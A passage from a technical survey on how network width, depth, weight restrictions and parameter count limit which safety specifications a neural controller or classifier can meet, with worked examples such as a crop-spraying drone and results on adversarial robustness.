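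Most systems do not separate so cleanly, but weak coupling between the parts can be enough. *Computing Lyapunov Functions Using Deep Neural Networks* (Grüne, 2021) uses networks to approximate Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function decreases along every path towards the system's goal, which proves that the system settles there. If the parts influence one another weakly enough (a small-gain condition), the whole system has a Lyapunov function that is a sum of terms, each depending on only a few variables. Grüne proved that, as long as the parts stay small, the number of neurons needed to approximate this sum to a fixed accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

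His result concerns the function that proves stability, not the controller. It suggests that controllers for such systems can be small too, but a designer would have to show that a safe controller has the same structure. A group of vehicles that each respond only to their nearest neighbours might qualify, but a robot arm whose joints all strongly affect one another probably would not.

### Control laws that a network can copy exactly

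A network can represent one important family of controllers exactly. In model predictive control (MPC), a computer plans a short sequence of control inputs that minimises a cost function while respecting limits on the states and inputs. It applies the first input, then plans again from the new state. If the system and limits are linear and the cost function is quadratic, the resulting controller is continuous and piecewise linear. Within each piece, the controller is linear because the same limits are binding, so the best plan follows from a set of linear equations.

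Karg and Lucia prove that deep ReLU networks can represent any such controller exactly, after rescaling its inputs and outputs. They write each output as the difference of two convex piecewise linear functions. Each such function is the maximum of its linear pieces, and a narrow network can compute that maximum one piece at a time. In each layer, one neuron per state variable passes that variable along, and one more neuron updates the largest value so far. Each convex function therefore needs a network whose width is the number of state variables plus one, and whose depth is at most the function's number of linear pieces.

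An exact copy has all the original controller's guarantees, so it needs no margin, but it may be very large. With one input and a plan of ten steps, the input at each step can be at its upper limit, its lower limit or neither, which gives up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Most of these usually never occur, but Karg and Lucia note that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the plan and the number of limits.

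The exact construction doesn't save memory either. With four state variables, one output and 100 pieces in each convex function, the two networks have about 6,000 weights and biases, while listing the 200 linear functions directly takes 1,000 numbers. Karg and Lucia use the theorem as motivation and then train smaller networks that approximate the controller. They report that these smaller networks need significantly less memory than earlier methods. An approximation doesn't automatically inherit the guarantees, so they also propose ways to correct its errors or estimate them statistically.

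An engineer can choose the architecture without working out the pieces, because sizing a two-level lattice network requires only an upper limit on their number. AReN, an earlier algorithm by Ferlez and Shoukry, uses this to generate an architecture that is guaranteed to be able to represent the optimal MPC controller for a linear system. They describe it as fully automatic but hard to generalise beyond MPC.

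### How many layers does an exact copy need?

If a specification leaves a margin for approximation error, one hidden layer is deep enough. As *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) explains, a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as desired. Depth can affect whether a specification can be satisfied only if the width is limited or the network has to match a function exactly.

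For exact copies, the problem reduces to computing the largest of several numbers. Every continuous piecewise linear function of n variables is a sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 linear functions. A network can find a maximum by comparing the numbers in pairs, then comparing the larger numbers from each pair, and so on. This takes log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up. In 2021, Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no network could compute the maximum with fewer.

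Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved this in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025). Finding the largest of five numbers by comparing them in pairs, as in a tournament, takes three hidden layers, but they do it with two. Their formula adds five terms, subtracts four others and halves the result. Each term is a maximum that two hidden layers can compute. If x₁ is the largest number, for example, one term equals 2x₁ and the other eight cancel in pairs. By applying this method repeatedly, they showed that log₃(n − 1) + 1 hidden layers, with the logarithm rounded up, are enough to compute any continuous piecewise linear function of n variables.

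New papers soon lowered that bound. For a controller with 100 inputs, the tournament needs 7 hidden layers and the method of Bakaev and colleagues needs 6. The best bound reported in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) is 4. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function, whatever its number of inputs. The paper gives two proofs, both developed with the help of AI models, and the proof checker Lean has verified a version of one. No general bound can be lower, because one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers.

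With unlimited width, a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute exactly any function that a deeper one can, but the width it needs may be enormous. Zimmermann's *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) gives an explicit construction for the maximum of N numbers. For seven numbers, which is what a function of six variables requires, the construction uses 29 neurons in the first hidden layer and about 11.7 million in the second. A network with three hidden layers that compares the numbers in pairs, as in a tournament, computes the same maximum with 20 neurons. Narrower networks with two hidden layers may exist, since Zimmermann's construction gives only an upper limit on the width needed.

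The precision of the weights matters too. Computers normally store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of 2. Brunck and colleagues cite a result by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert implying that, with such weights, finding the largest of n numbers exactly takes at least log₃(n) hidden layers, rounded up, so two layers cannot be enough for ten or more numbers. The two-layer construction also has to divide by other primes, and a computer would round the resulting weights. If the specification leaves a margin, storing the weights with enough digits keeps the rounding error within it.

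## Which specifications does an architecture rule out, whatever its parameter count?

A chain of single neurons is too narrow to operate the brake, however deep it is. Networks with more inputs have the same problem at larger widths. A designer can also rule out a specification by restricting the weights or choosing a network with too little memory.

### Acting only inside a bounded zone

Suppose a crop-spraying drone reads its position as two coordinates and sprays whenever its controller's output is above 0. It must spray everywhere within 1 km of the centre of a field and nowhere beyond 1.5 km. Between those distances, it may spray or not.

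A ReLU network with at most two neurons per layer cannot meet this specification, however many layers it has. Beise and colleagues prove that if no layer is wider than the number of inputs (here two), every connected part of every decision region, the set of inputs that get the same answer, is unbounded. The region where the drone sprays will therefore reach the edge of any box drawn round the field, however large. The theorem also holds for continuous activation functions (the fixed function that each neuron applies) that always increase or always decrease.

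The proof starts at the last layer, where each comparison between the network's outputs divides the space in two along a flat boundary. Enclosing a point in the plane takes at least three straight boundaries, and a network this narrow has too few, so the region is open on at least one side. The earlier layers cannot close it. Where all their neurons are positive, they only stretch, turn and shift the plane. Where some neuron outputs 0, lowering its weighted sum further without changing the other sums in its layer has no effect on later layers. The network therefore gives the same answer all the way to the edge of the box.

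A third neuron is enough to meet the specification. Suppose three ReLU neurons each measure how far the drone has moved in one of three directions, 120 degrees apart. The sum of their outputs is always between 0.87 and 1 times the drone's distance from the centre. If the controller outputs 1.15 minus this sum, the result is at least 0.15 within 1 km and about −0.15 or less beyond 1.5 km. This network has 13 parameters, while a width-2 network with a hundred hidden layers has 603 and cannot meet the specification.

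The required width depends on how many inputs the zone is bounded in. If the drone also reads its battery level and the wind speed, but the zone stays the same, a width of 3 is still enough. A width of 2 is still too small, because fixing those two readings leaves a network with two inputs.

Beise and colleagues tested the theorem by training networks to separate an inner sphere from an outer one, with 2, 3, 8 or 20 inputs and up to ten layers. They trained each architecture 100 times. No network whose width equalled the number of inputs ever classified the whole test set correctly. Some networks with one more neuron per layer did, but with 8 and 20 inputs, training never found suitable weights for some of these wider architectures, even though such weights exist.

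### Right on average, wrong somewhere

Hanin and Sellke (2017) prove in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* that a network with one more neuron per layer than it has inputs can approximate any continuous function with one output as closely as desired, everywhere on a bounded set. They also prove that one neuron fewer is not enough. Their construction has the same layout as Karg and Lucia's exact copies of MPC controllers, but the extra neuron can keep the smaller of two values as well as the larger. The number of layers can be very large. For the drone's two coordinates, halving the permitted error multiplies their bound on the depth by eight.

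Hanin and Sellke show that the minimum width for a controller with several outputs is more than the number of inputs and at most the number of inputs plus outputs. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (2025) extends these limits to several variants of ReLU, including leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. According to the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), the exact minimum for leaky ReLU with one output is again the number of inputs plus one.

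The required width can be smaller when the error is averaged over the inputs. In *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation Using ReLU Networks on Compact Domain*, Kim, Min and Park (2023) prove that the width then only has to equal the number of inputs, the number of outputs or 2, whichever is largest. For the drone, that is a width of 2. This doesn't contradict Hanin and Sellke, who measure the largest error anywhere.

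Kim and colleagues divide the inputs into small cells. The first part of their network assigns a single code number to almost all of each cell, and the second part turns each code number into the desired output. The bad errors end up in the thin slivers left over, which get arbitrary code numbers. The total area of these slivers can be as small as one likes, but it cannot be zero. The theorem on decision regions also implies that the drone must spray along some unbroken strip from the field to the edge of the area.

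Suppose the area is 10 km by 10 km and the strip is 1 metre wide. Outside the permitted zone, the strip is about 3.5 km long and covers 0.0035% of the area. A test at 10,000 random positions would miss it about 70% of the time. But a drone that flies once round the field must cross the strip, however thin it is. At 20 m/s, with 50 control updates a second, the drone moves 0.4 metres between updates, so at least two updates fall inside the strip and turn the sprayer on. Whether a safety specification is met therefore depends on the largest error, which can be large even when the average error is small.

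The same distinction explains why narrow networks often do well on standard datasets. Beise and colleagues trained networks far narrower than 784 neurons to correctly classify every training image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The unbounded regions can pass between these images because they are a finite set of points, whereas a specification that covers every input in a zone leaves no such gaps.

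A controller with more outputs than inputs can need extra width for another reason. As a single input varies, two outputs trace a curve in the plane. Kim and colleagues show that a width-2 network cannot closely follow certain curves that cross themselves, because such a network is nearly one-to-one and cannot reproduce the crossing, where two separate inputs give the same output. In general, when outputs outnumber inputs but are at most twice as many, the width must exceed the number of outputs.

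### Zones that must stay apart

Some specifications require the same action in two separate zones. For example, an alarm that reads temperature and humidity might have to sound when a store is too cold or too hot, but not in between. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that some networks can't keep such zones apart. They make three assumptions:

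- No hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, starting from the number of inputs.
- The activation function is continuous, always increases and can output any number. Leaky ReLU qualifies, but ReLU and the sigmoid do not.
- Every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, which means that the layer loses no more information than its width forces it to.

Every decision region is then connected. In the example, this means that some path of inputs leads from "too cold" to "too hot" through ordinary temperatures, with the alarm sounding all the way.

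All three assumptions matter. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a ReLU network, with two hidden layers of two neurons each, that has a region in two separate parts. They also show that two leaky ReLU neurons can separate the zones if both give the second input zero weight, which violates the full-rank condition. They argue that training almost never produces such weights exactly.

If both neurons give humidity a tiny weight, the matrix has full rank and the two parts of the alarm region join, but only at enormous values of humidity. Real humidity lies between 0 and 100%, so the network can still meet a specification limited to that range. The result on connected regions therefore rules out much less than the result on unbounded regions, which applies inside every box of inputs.

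Nguyen and colleagues also looked for a connecting path in a trained network. They rotated one image of the digit 1 to make two classes, one with images within 5 degrees of the original and the other with images tilted by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. A network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden neurons learned the training set perfectly. They then found a path from a left-tilted digit to a right-tilted one on which the network confidently classified all of the roughly 20,000 points they checked as tilted, including some images that looked upright. This confirms that the path exists, but it doesn't show that the narrow layer caused the errors on upright images, because wider networks also make such errors and the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

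### Networks that can fold

Narrow ReLU networks fail at these tasks because they cannot fold the input space. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, study a three-dimensional case in which the two classes are rings interlocked like links in a chain, and neither surrounds the other. They prove that no ReLU network with three neurons per layer can separate the rings, whatever its depth.

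The proof tracks the linking number, which counts how many times one ring winds through the other. It is 1 or −1 for the interlocking rings and 0 for any two sets that a plane separates. A layer with an invertible weight matrix can at most change the number's sign. ReLU moves points steadily along each coordinate and never carries one ring through the other. A layer that flattens the space makes the rings meet, and no later layer can separate the points that have merged.

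In Ren and Lim's experiments, the average accuracy of ReLU networks fell from 84.3% with 3 layers to 50.3% with 20, and the best of 30 runs did not exceed 92.8% at any depth. They attribute the decline to harder training, which adds to the topological limit. With GELU, an activation function that dips slightly before it rises, some runs reached 100% at depths between 5 and 12.

Shortcut connections also solved the problem, with the best runs reaching 100% at every depth from 3 to 8. A layer with a shortcut can compute x + 2·max(0, −x), which equals |x| and so folds the number line in half. Hanin and Sellke point out that, with enough shortcuts, even a network of width 1 can approximate any continuous function. To do this, each neuron of a wide hidden layer becomes a separate layer connected directly to the input and the output. So an engineer who needs a bounded zone but has only narrow layers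 can add shortcuts instead of widening them.

### Restrictions on the weights

Designers sometimes restrict the weights so that every network in the architecture meets part of the specification. A common restriction keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below 1, so that an error in a sensor reading changes the output by no more than the size of the error. Designers usually do this by preventing each layer from increasing the distance between any two inputs.

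*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that a ReLU network restricted in this way cannot compute |x|, whatever its width and depth. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so every layer has to pass on the full slope. A ReLU neuron passes on the slope only where its output is positive, so the neurons that carry the slope would have to be positive for every input. That would make the network linear, which |x| is not. The steepest multiple of |x| that two hidden neurons can compute is |x|/2, which would halve the brake controller's margin.

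Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts neuron values within small groups. Sorting rearranges values without shrinking them, so it preserves the full slope. For example, two neurons with the values x/√2 and −x/√2 become |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2 after sorting. Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then produce |x|, and neither layer increases distances.

They prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the limit on each layer after the first is based on the largest change in any coordinate. They leave open whether this also holds when the limit is based on Euclidean distance, as in the example. In a test with cone-shaped functions of 128 variables, where a perfect score is 1, restricted ReLU networks scored 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven. Networks that sorted whole layers scored 1.00 at both depths.

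Ordinary ReLU networks can compute |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, so the obstacle is the separate limit on each layer. *ExLipBaB* (2026) reports that ReLU networks trained on |x| without restrictions had true Lipschitz constants very close to 1 in most of 20 runs. Layer-by-layer estimates of the constant were too high by almost 200% on average. Applying the slope limit to such an estimate therefore excludes many networks that already meet it.

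Another restriction requires every weight to be zero or positive, which makes the network's output monotone, meaning that it never falls when an input rises. This would guarantee, for example, that a higher temperature reading never reduces the cooling of a reactor. But *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) shows that a ReLU network with this restriction can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It therefore cannot follow a cooling curve that rises quickly and then levels off. On the interval from 0 to 1, every such network differs from √x by at least 1/8 at some point, whatever its size.

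Threshold neurons, which output 1 when their weighted sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, remove this limit. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers of them with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function, but the network can need a very large number of neurons. They describe a monotone function of d variables that unrestricted threshold networks can approximate with a number of neurons polynomial in d. Any network with non-negative weights needs at least e^(d^α) neurons, for some fixed α above 0, to come within 1/2 of this function everywhere. The result comes from the theory of logic circuits, where removing NOT gates can make a circuit exponentially larger even if its function can be computed without them.

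### Restrictions on the output

A safer way to build in a constraint is to leave the weights alone and correct the output. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) adds a final layer that moves any forbidden output into the permitted set. For instance, suppose the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second. If the network produces (3, 5), the layer changes it to (4, 4), the nearest permitted pair. The layer does not change outputs that already satisfy the constraint.

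The layer handles upper and lower bounds on weighted sums of the outputs, and the bounds may depend on the input. Min and Azizan assume that some output satisfies all the constraints at every input, and that the weighted sums are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than there are outputs. Under these assumptions, they prove that the combined network can still approximate every continuous function that satisfies the constraints. With a single constraint, this is because moving an output to the nearest permitted point cannot take it further from a target inside the permitted set.

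The drone's designer could require the output to be at most 1.25 − r, where r is the distance from the centre in kilometres. The layer outputs the smaller of the network's value and 1.25 − r. With this layer, even a network that always outputs 1 meets the whole specification. The drone sprays within 1 km, where the layer's output is at least 0.25, and does not spray beyond 1.5 km, where the output is at most −0.25.

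The layer makes hidden neurons unnecessary here only because the designer has written the zone into the constraint by hand. This is harder when the specification covers a whole trajectory. For example, before the layer can enforce a limit on braking distance, the designer has to convert it into a limit on the brake command at each state, which requires some knowledge of the viability kernel. Min and Azizan's assumptions fail at any state where no output satisfies the constraints.

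### Counting the states a task needs

Suppose a motor must stop when a fault signal arrives, stay off until someone presses a reset button, and run at all other times. When neither signal is present, the right action depends on which came last. A feedforward network that sees only the current signals cannot meet this specification because it lacks the one bit of memory needed to record that.

Bounded synthesis, the search for an implementation with at most n states, can show how much memory a specification needs. *Bounded Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2013) describes a form in which the machine's current state fixes its output and, together with the input, determines the next state. A solver looks for outputs and transitions that satisfy the specification for every possible sequence of inputs, and either finds them or proves that no machine with at most n states can satisfy it.

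*Information Flow Guided Synthesis with Unbounded Communication* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and Moses, 2024) includes a communication protocol whose output at each step must equal the input bit from the step before. A machine with one state always outputs the same bit, so it fails once the input changes. With two states and a fixed starting state, there are 16 ways to choose the transitions and 4 ways to choose the outputs, and two of the resulting 64 machines satisfy the specification. Both enter one state after a 0 and the other after a 1, and their outputs differ only at the first step, which the specification leaves open.

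If the output has to lag the input by ten steps, the machine must store the last ten bits, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A recurrent network, which feeds some of its values back to itself at the next step, can do this if it has enough memory. One stored 8-bit number allows only 256 states, which is too few, but two allow up to 65,536. Here a negative answer from the solver is much stronger evidence than failed training, because it rules out every machine of that size.

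### What a transformer can track in one pass

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can access everything in its input, so it does not have to store earlier signals. But it has a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and some tasks seem to need a number of steps that grows with the input's length.

Suppose five identical containers stand in a row and one holds a hazardous sample. A model reads a log of which pairs of containers workers have swapped, and must allow people to open every container except the hazardous one. A machine with five states, one for each position of the sample, can do this for a log of any length by reading one swap at a time.

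Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a limited kind of circuit can simulate any fixed-depth transformer whose numerical precision grows only slowly with input length. These circuits have a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with input length, and their gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on. TC⁰ is the class of problems these circuits can solve. The circuits can count, so they can tell whether a switch has been flipped an odd number of times.

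Tracking the sample among four or fewer containers is in TC⁰. Tracking it among five appears to be harder. Barrington showed in the 1980s that the five-container problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no fixed-depth transformer can track the sample through logs of every length in one pass, even with billions of parameters.

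The belief that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ appears to have still been unproved in May 2026, when *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) described a related claim, that ordinary transformers cannot simulate modular arithmetic, as a conjecture. According to Guo, the strongest unconditional progress towards proving it is a lower bound for a weaker kind of circuit. If someone proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, this argument against transformers would fail.

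Even if the belief is true, the argument rules out only a single depth that works for logs of every length. Extra layers still help when the log has a maximum length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each round needs only a fixed number of layers, and a log of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds.

Letting the transformer write out intermediate steps removes the limit. It can write down the sample's position after each swap, then read that position back and apply the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can simulate any finite-state machine using a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. With a polynomial number of steps, they can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. But the steps take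 time, so the limit may return if the specification also sets a deadline.

Guo argues that accuracy has a further ceiling, set only by the number of layers and the size of the vector that a transformer keeps for each position. The ceilings measured across twelve transformer architectures lie at reasoning depths between 19 and 31. If the transformer may write down each position in the container log, no such ceiling can hold for every choice of weights, because Merrill and Sabharwal's construction works for logs of any length. The measured ceilings could still reflect the weights that training finds in practice.

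## Does robustness need a larger network than accuracy does?

Researchers have studied how much capacity robustness requires more than they have for any other specification. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) illustrates the requirement with a network that must tell apart points on two concentric circles. In the plane, a ReLU network's decision boundary consists of straight segments, at most one for each flat piece of the function it computes. If the circles have radii 1 and 1.5, the boundary needs at least 4 segments to separate them. It needs at least 8 if the answer must also stay correct when the input moves by up to 0.2, and at least 18 if the input can move by up to 0.24.

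These numbers come from one formula. Let r₁ and r₂ be the radii of the circles and ε the robustness radius, which is the size of the disturbance the network must withstand. The boundary has to stay outside a circle of radius r₁ + ε and inside one of radius r₂ − ε. The longest segment that fits touches the inner circle at its midpoint and has both ends on the outer one. Lines from the centre to the midpoint and to one end form a right triangle with half the segment, and the angle between them is arccos((r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε)). The whole segment covers twice that angle. The boundary must go all the way round, which is an angle of 2π, so the number of segments is at least

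π / arccos((r₁ + ε)/(r₂ − ε))

For ε = 0.24, the ratio is 1.24/1.26, the angle is about 0.178 radians, and the formula gives 17.6, which rounds up to 18 segments. The strip left for the boundary is 0.02 wide. Once the strip is this narrow, making it four times narrower roughly doubles the number of segments. At ε = 0.25 the strip disappears, and no classifier of any size can satisfy the specification.

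The crop-spraying drone has the same two radii, in kilometres. Three neurons in one layer divide the plane into at most seven pieces, so no weights give the eight segments needed to tolerate a position error of 0.2 km. Nine neurons that measure distance in directions 40 degrees apart give a regular 18-sided boundary, which is enough to tolerate even a 0.24 km error. The more robust controller therefore needs a larger network, but 37 parameters are enough, compared with 13 for the original.

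The number of pieces grows much faster in higher dimensions. For two spheres in ten dimensions, with the same radii and ε = 0.24, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound is about 40 million pieces. But a network can have far more pieces than neurons. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of ten squares, and 25 ReLU neurons can approximate each square closely enough, so one hidden layer of 250 neurons satisfies the specification. Proving that robustness needs a large network therefore requires counting parameters directly.

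### Correct answers around every training example

For real data, the natural measure of difficulty is the class separation, the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. A disturbance of half the separation could turn the two closest such examples into the same input, and no classifier could then label both correctly. For smaller disturbances, a robust classifier always exists, because it can give each input the label of the nearest training example. The remaining question is how large a network must be to represent such a classifier.

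Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that about N·d parameters are enough to fit N training examples robustly, where each example has d inputs, if the robustness radius is less than a quarter of the separation. About √N parameters are enough to fit them without robustness. These counts and those below leave out constants and logarithms. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, N·d is about 47 million and √N is about 245.

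In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study how the required network size depends on ρ, the ratio of the robustness radius to half the separation. This ratio runs from 0 to 1, and in the two-circle example it is 0.8 for a radius of 0.2 and 0.96 for a radius of 0.24. They prove that when ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough for robustness, as they are for accuracy alone. But for data of MNIST's size, that threshold is about one ten-millionth, which is too small to be of practical use.

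Kim and colleagues prove that, at larger ratios, some data sets need a first layer whose width is at least ρ² times the smaller of d and N − 1. In one such data set, the origin has one label and the d points at distance 1 along each axis have the other. If robustness isn't required, a single neuron that sums the inputs can separate the two classes.

Robustness requires the network to give the same label throughout a ball of radius ρ/2 around each example. A first layer of m neurons responds to movement in at most m directions. Each axis point must be at least ρ from the origin when distance is measured only in those directions. Otherwise the two balls would overlap, and the network would give the same output for a point in each. The squares of these d distances add up to at most m, and each must be at least ρ², so m must be at least ρ²d. With 784 inputs, the first layer needs at least 196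 neurons for ρ = 0.5 and 636 for ρ = 0.9.

The exact number of parameters that robustness requires is still unknown. For data of MNIST's size and ρ = 0.5, the results of Kim and colleagues imply that about 150,000 parameters are necessary in the worst case and about 2.3 billion are enough. The 2.3 billion figure exceeds Li and colleagues' 47 million partly because Li and colleagues count only non-zero weights, while Kim and colleagues count every weight in the layout.

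### Correct answers around new examples

A safety specification usually covers more than the training examples. Li and colleagues also study the robust test error, which is the share of new examples for which some permitted disturbance produces a wrong answer. They prove that keeping this error low can require exponentially many parameters in d, even if the classes are linearly separable.

Their proof uses a grid with K points along each of the first d − 1 coordinates. The last coordinate is 1/2 plus or minus a tiny amount, and the sign determines the label. A single neuron can compute the label from the last coordinate, but a disturbance larger than the tiny amount can move every point's last coordinate to 1/2 and hide the sign. A robust network must therefore determine the label from the point's position in the grid, and the labels may follow any pattern. Since the grid has K^(d−1) positions,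 the same counting argument as for approximation shows that the network needs at least about K^((d−1)/2) weights, which grows exponentially with d.

The full proof also allows for networks that get a small share of the points wrong, which weakens the bound. With a separation of 0.1, the bound is of order 10^((d−1)/6), or roughly 10 billion parameters for a network with 61 inputs. The same argument applies to any family of models whose ability to produce patterns grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so a different activation function is unlikely to help.

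The labels in this construction follow no rule, so a robust network has to act as an enormous lookup table. Real images have more structure because their pixels do not vary independently. Li and colleagues cite work that reduced MNIST's 784 pixels to about 10 numbers per image. For data that varies in only k ways, they prove that the network size needed depends exponentially on k (times a logarithm of d) instead of on d.

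They also prove a lower bound that is exponential in k, but it may rule out very little. With k = 10, d = 784 and a separation of 0.1 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is about 2 parameters. With a separation of 0.01, it is about 180,000.

### The law of robustness

Training labels often contain errors, and a network that fits all of them has to reproduce the errors too. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a limit on how smooth such a network can be. Take n training examples with d inputs each, and suppose that the labels are partly random. If a network with p parameters fits the examples more closely than this randomness should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

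√(n·d/p)

With as many parameters as examples, this is √d, or 28 for MNIST. To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing with the dimension, the network needs about n·d parameters. For MNIST, that is 60,000 × 784 ≈ 47 million parameters. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network needs about 50,000 × 3,072 ≈ 154 million parameters.

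The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L and labels that are +1 or −1 at random. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which means that any function with a limited slope stays close to its average on almost all of the d-dimensional data. Such a function cannot be near +1 on one large share of the data and near −1 on another, so it is near the rarer of the two values with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). A sizeable share of the n examples have that value as their label, so the chance that the function fits them all is about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can compute only about e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the data only if p is at least about nd/L².

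For typical data that satisfies the assumptions, n(d + 1) parameters are also enough for a smooth fit. The fit is a sum of smooth bumps, one at each training example, with a height equal to that example's label. The bumps do not overlap, because random points in many dimensions lie far apart. This shows that a suitable function exists, but a particular architecture may still fail to represent or learn it. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues finding that networks with random, fixed hidden weights remain non-robust at every size in the setting they study.

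Isoperimetry holds for idealised data, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, but nobody knows how well it describes photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption. For arbitrary data in a bounded region, the bound falls to about √(n/p), which no longer implies that a smooth fit needs more parameters than examples. Peter proves that the original rate still holds under a weaker assumption than isoperimetry, as long as the network is not too large for the number of examples. Above that size the bound drops, and for some data the Lipschitz constant can be that low.

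Bubeck and Sellke also assume that the weights are not extremely large. Without this condition, their law fails for networks with three layers. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that it holds for two-layer networks with any weights. Peter reports that Shmalo proved this up to a logarithmic factor in July 2026.

A developer can avoid the law by stopping training before the network fits the noise in the labels. Training a large network and then a smaller one to imitate it does not help, because almost the same bound applies to the smaller network.

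The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying all of a network's output scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any decision. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. They prove that a classifier that fits noisy data too closely has a stability of at most about √(p/(n·d)) when d is large, so a stable fit again needs about n·d parameters. They assume isoperimetry and that no classifier in the class has zero error on new data. High stability, like low average error, still allows the specification to fail on a few inputs.

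### Why these results do not conflict

The number of parameters ranges from √N to an exponential in d because the theorems ask for different things.

| What the network must do | Data | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fit N training examples | Any distinct examples | About √N are enough |
| Be correct everywhere near N training examples | Any separated classes | About N·d are enough at moderate radii |
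| Be correct everywhere near most new examples | Worst case, with labels that follow no rule | Exponentially many in d are needed |
| Fit n training examples with a small Lipschitz constant | Isoperimetric inputs, partly random labels | About n·d are needed |

Li and colleagues' construction works for any labels, including random ones. Bubeck and Sellke show that roughly the same number of parameters is necessary when the labels are partly random and the fit must be smooth, so the two results agree. The exponential bound applies to new examples, about which the training set may contain no information.

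The noise assumption matters most for a safety specification. Suppose two classes of 784-pixel images lie on either side of a wide, flat gap and every label is correct. A single weighted sum with 785 parameters then classifies all the images robustly, however many there are. This is consistent with the law of robustness, because correct labels leave no random errors to fit.

Most specifications, like the drone's, also require correct answers rather than answers that match faulty labels. An engineer therefore cannot conclude that a network with fewer than n·d parameters is too small to satisfy a specification. That conclusion would require a bound for the particular specification, like the count of segments between the two circles.

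### What happens when the networks get larger

Experiments on robustness usually use adversarial training. At each step, an attack searches for the permitted disturbance that most increases the network's error, and the network trains on the disturbed input. In an early study, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started with a very small network for MNIST and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training. With adversarial training against a strong attack, they gave the same answer for every image, which made them perfectly stable but right only about a tenth of the time.

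According to Bubeck and Sellke's reading of these results, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If MNIST images vary in 15 to 150 ways, n·d is between 0.9 and 9 million, close to the upper part of that range of parameter counts. They call the comparison "highly speculative", partly because the experiment measured accuracy on new images while the law concerns the fit to training images. The collapse of the small networks also does not prove that they had no robust weights, since training may have failed to find such weights.

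The training method can change how a network's size affects its robustness. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that, with ordinary training, intermediate-sized networks were the most robust. With adversarial training, robustness to simple one-step attacks kept rising with size up to the largest networks tested, which were twice the normal size.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that extra width can fail to help even with adversarial training. They trained 34-layer networks of three widths on CIFAR-10. The training objective added a term for errors on ordinary images to a term, weighted by λ, for changes in the output under attack. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly under attack.

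| Relative width | λ = 6 | Best λ tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 48.0% (λ = 9) |
| 5 | 54.5% | 55.6% (λ = 12) |
| 10 | 54.2% | 56.4% (λ = 18) |

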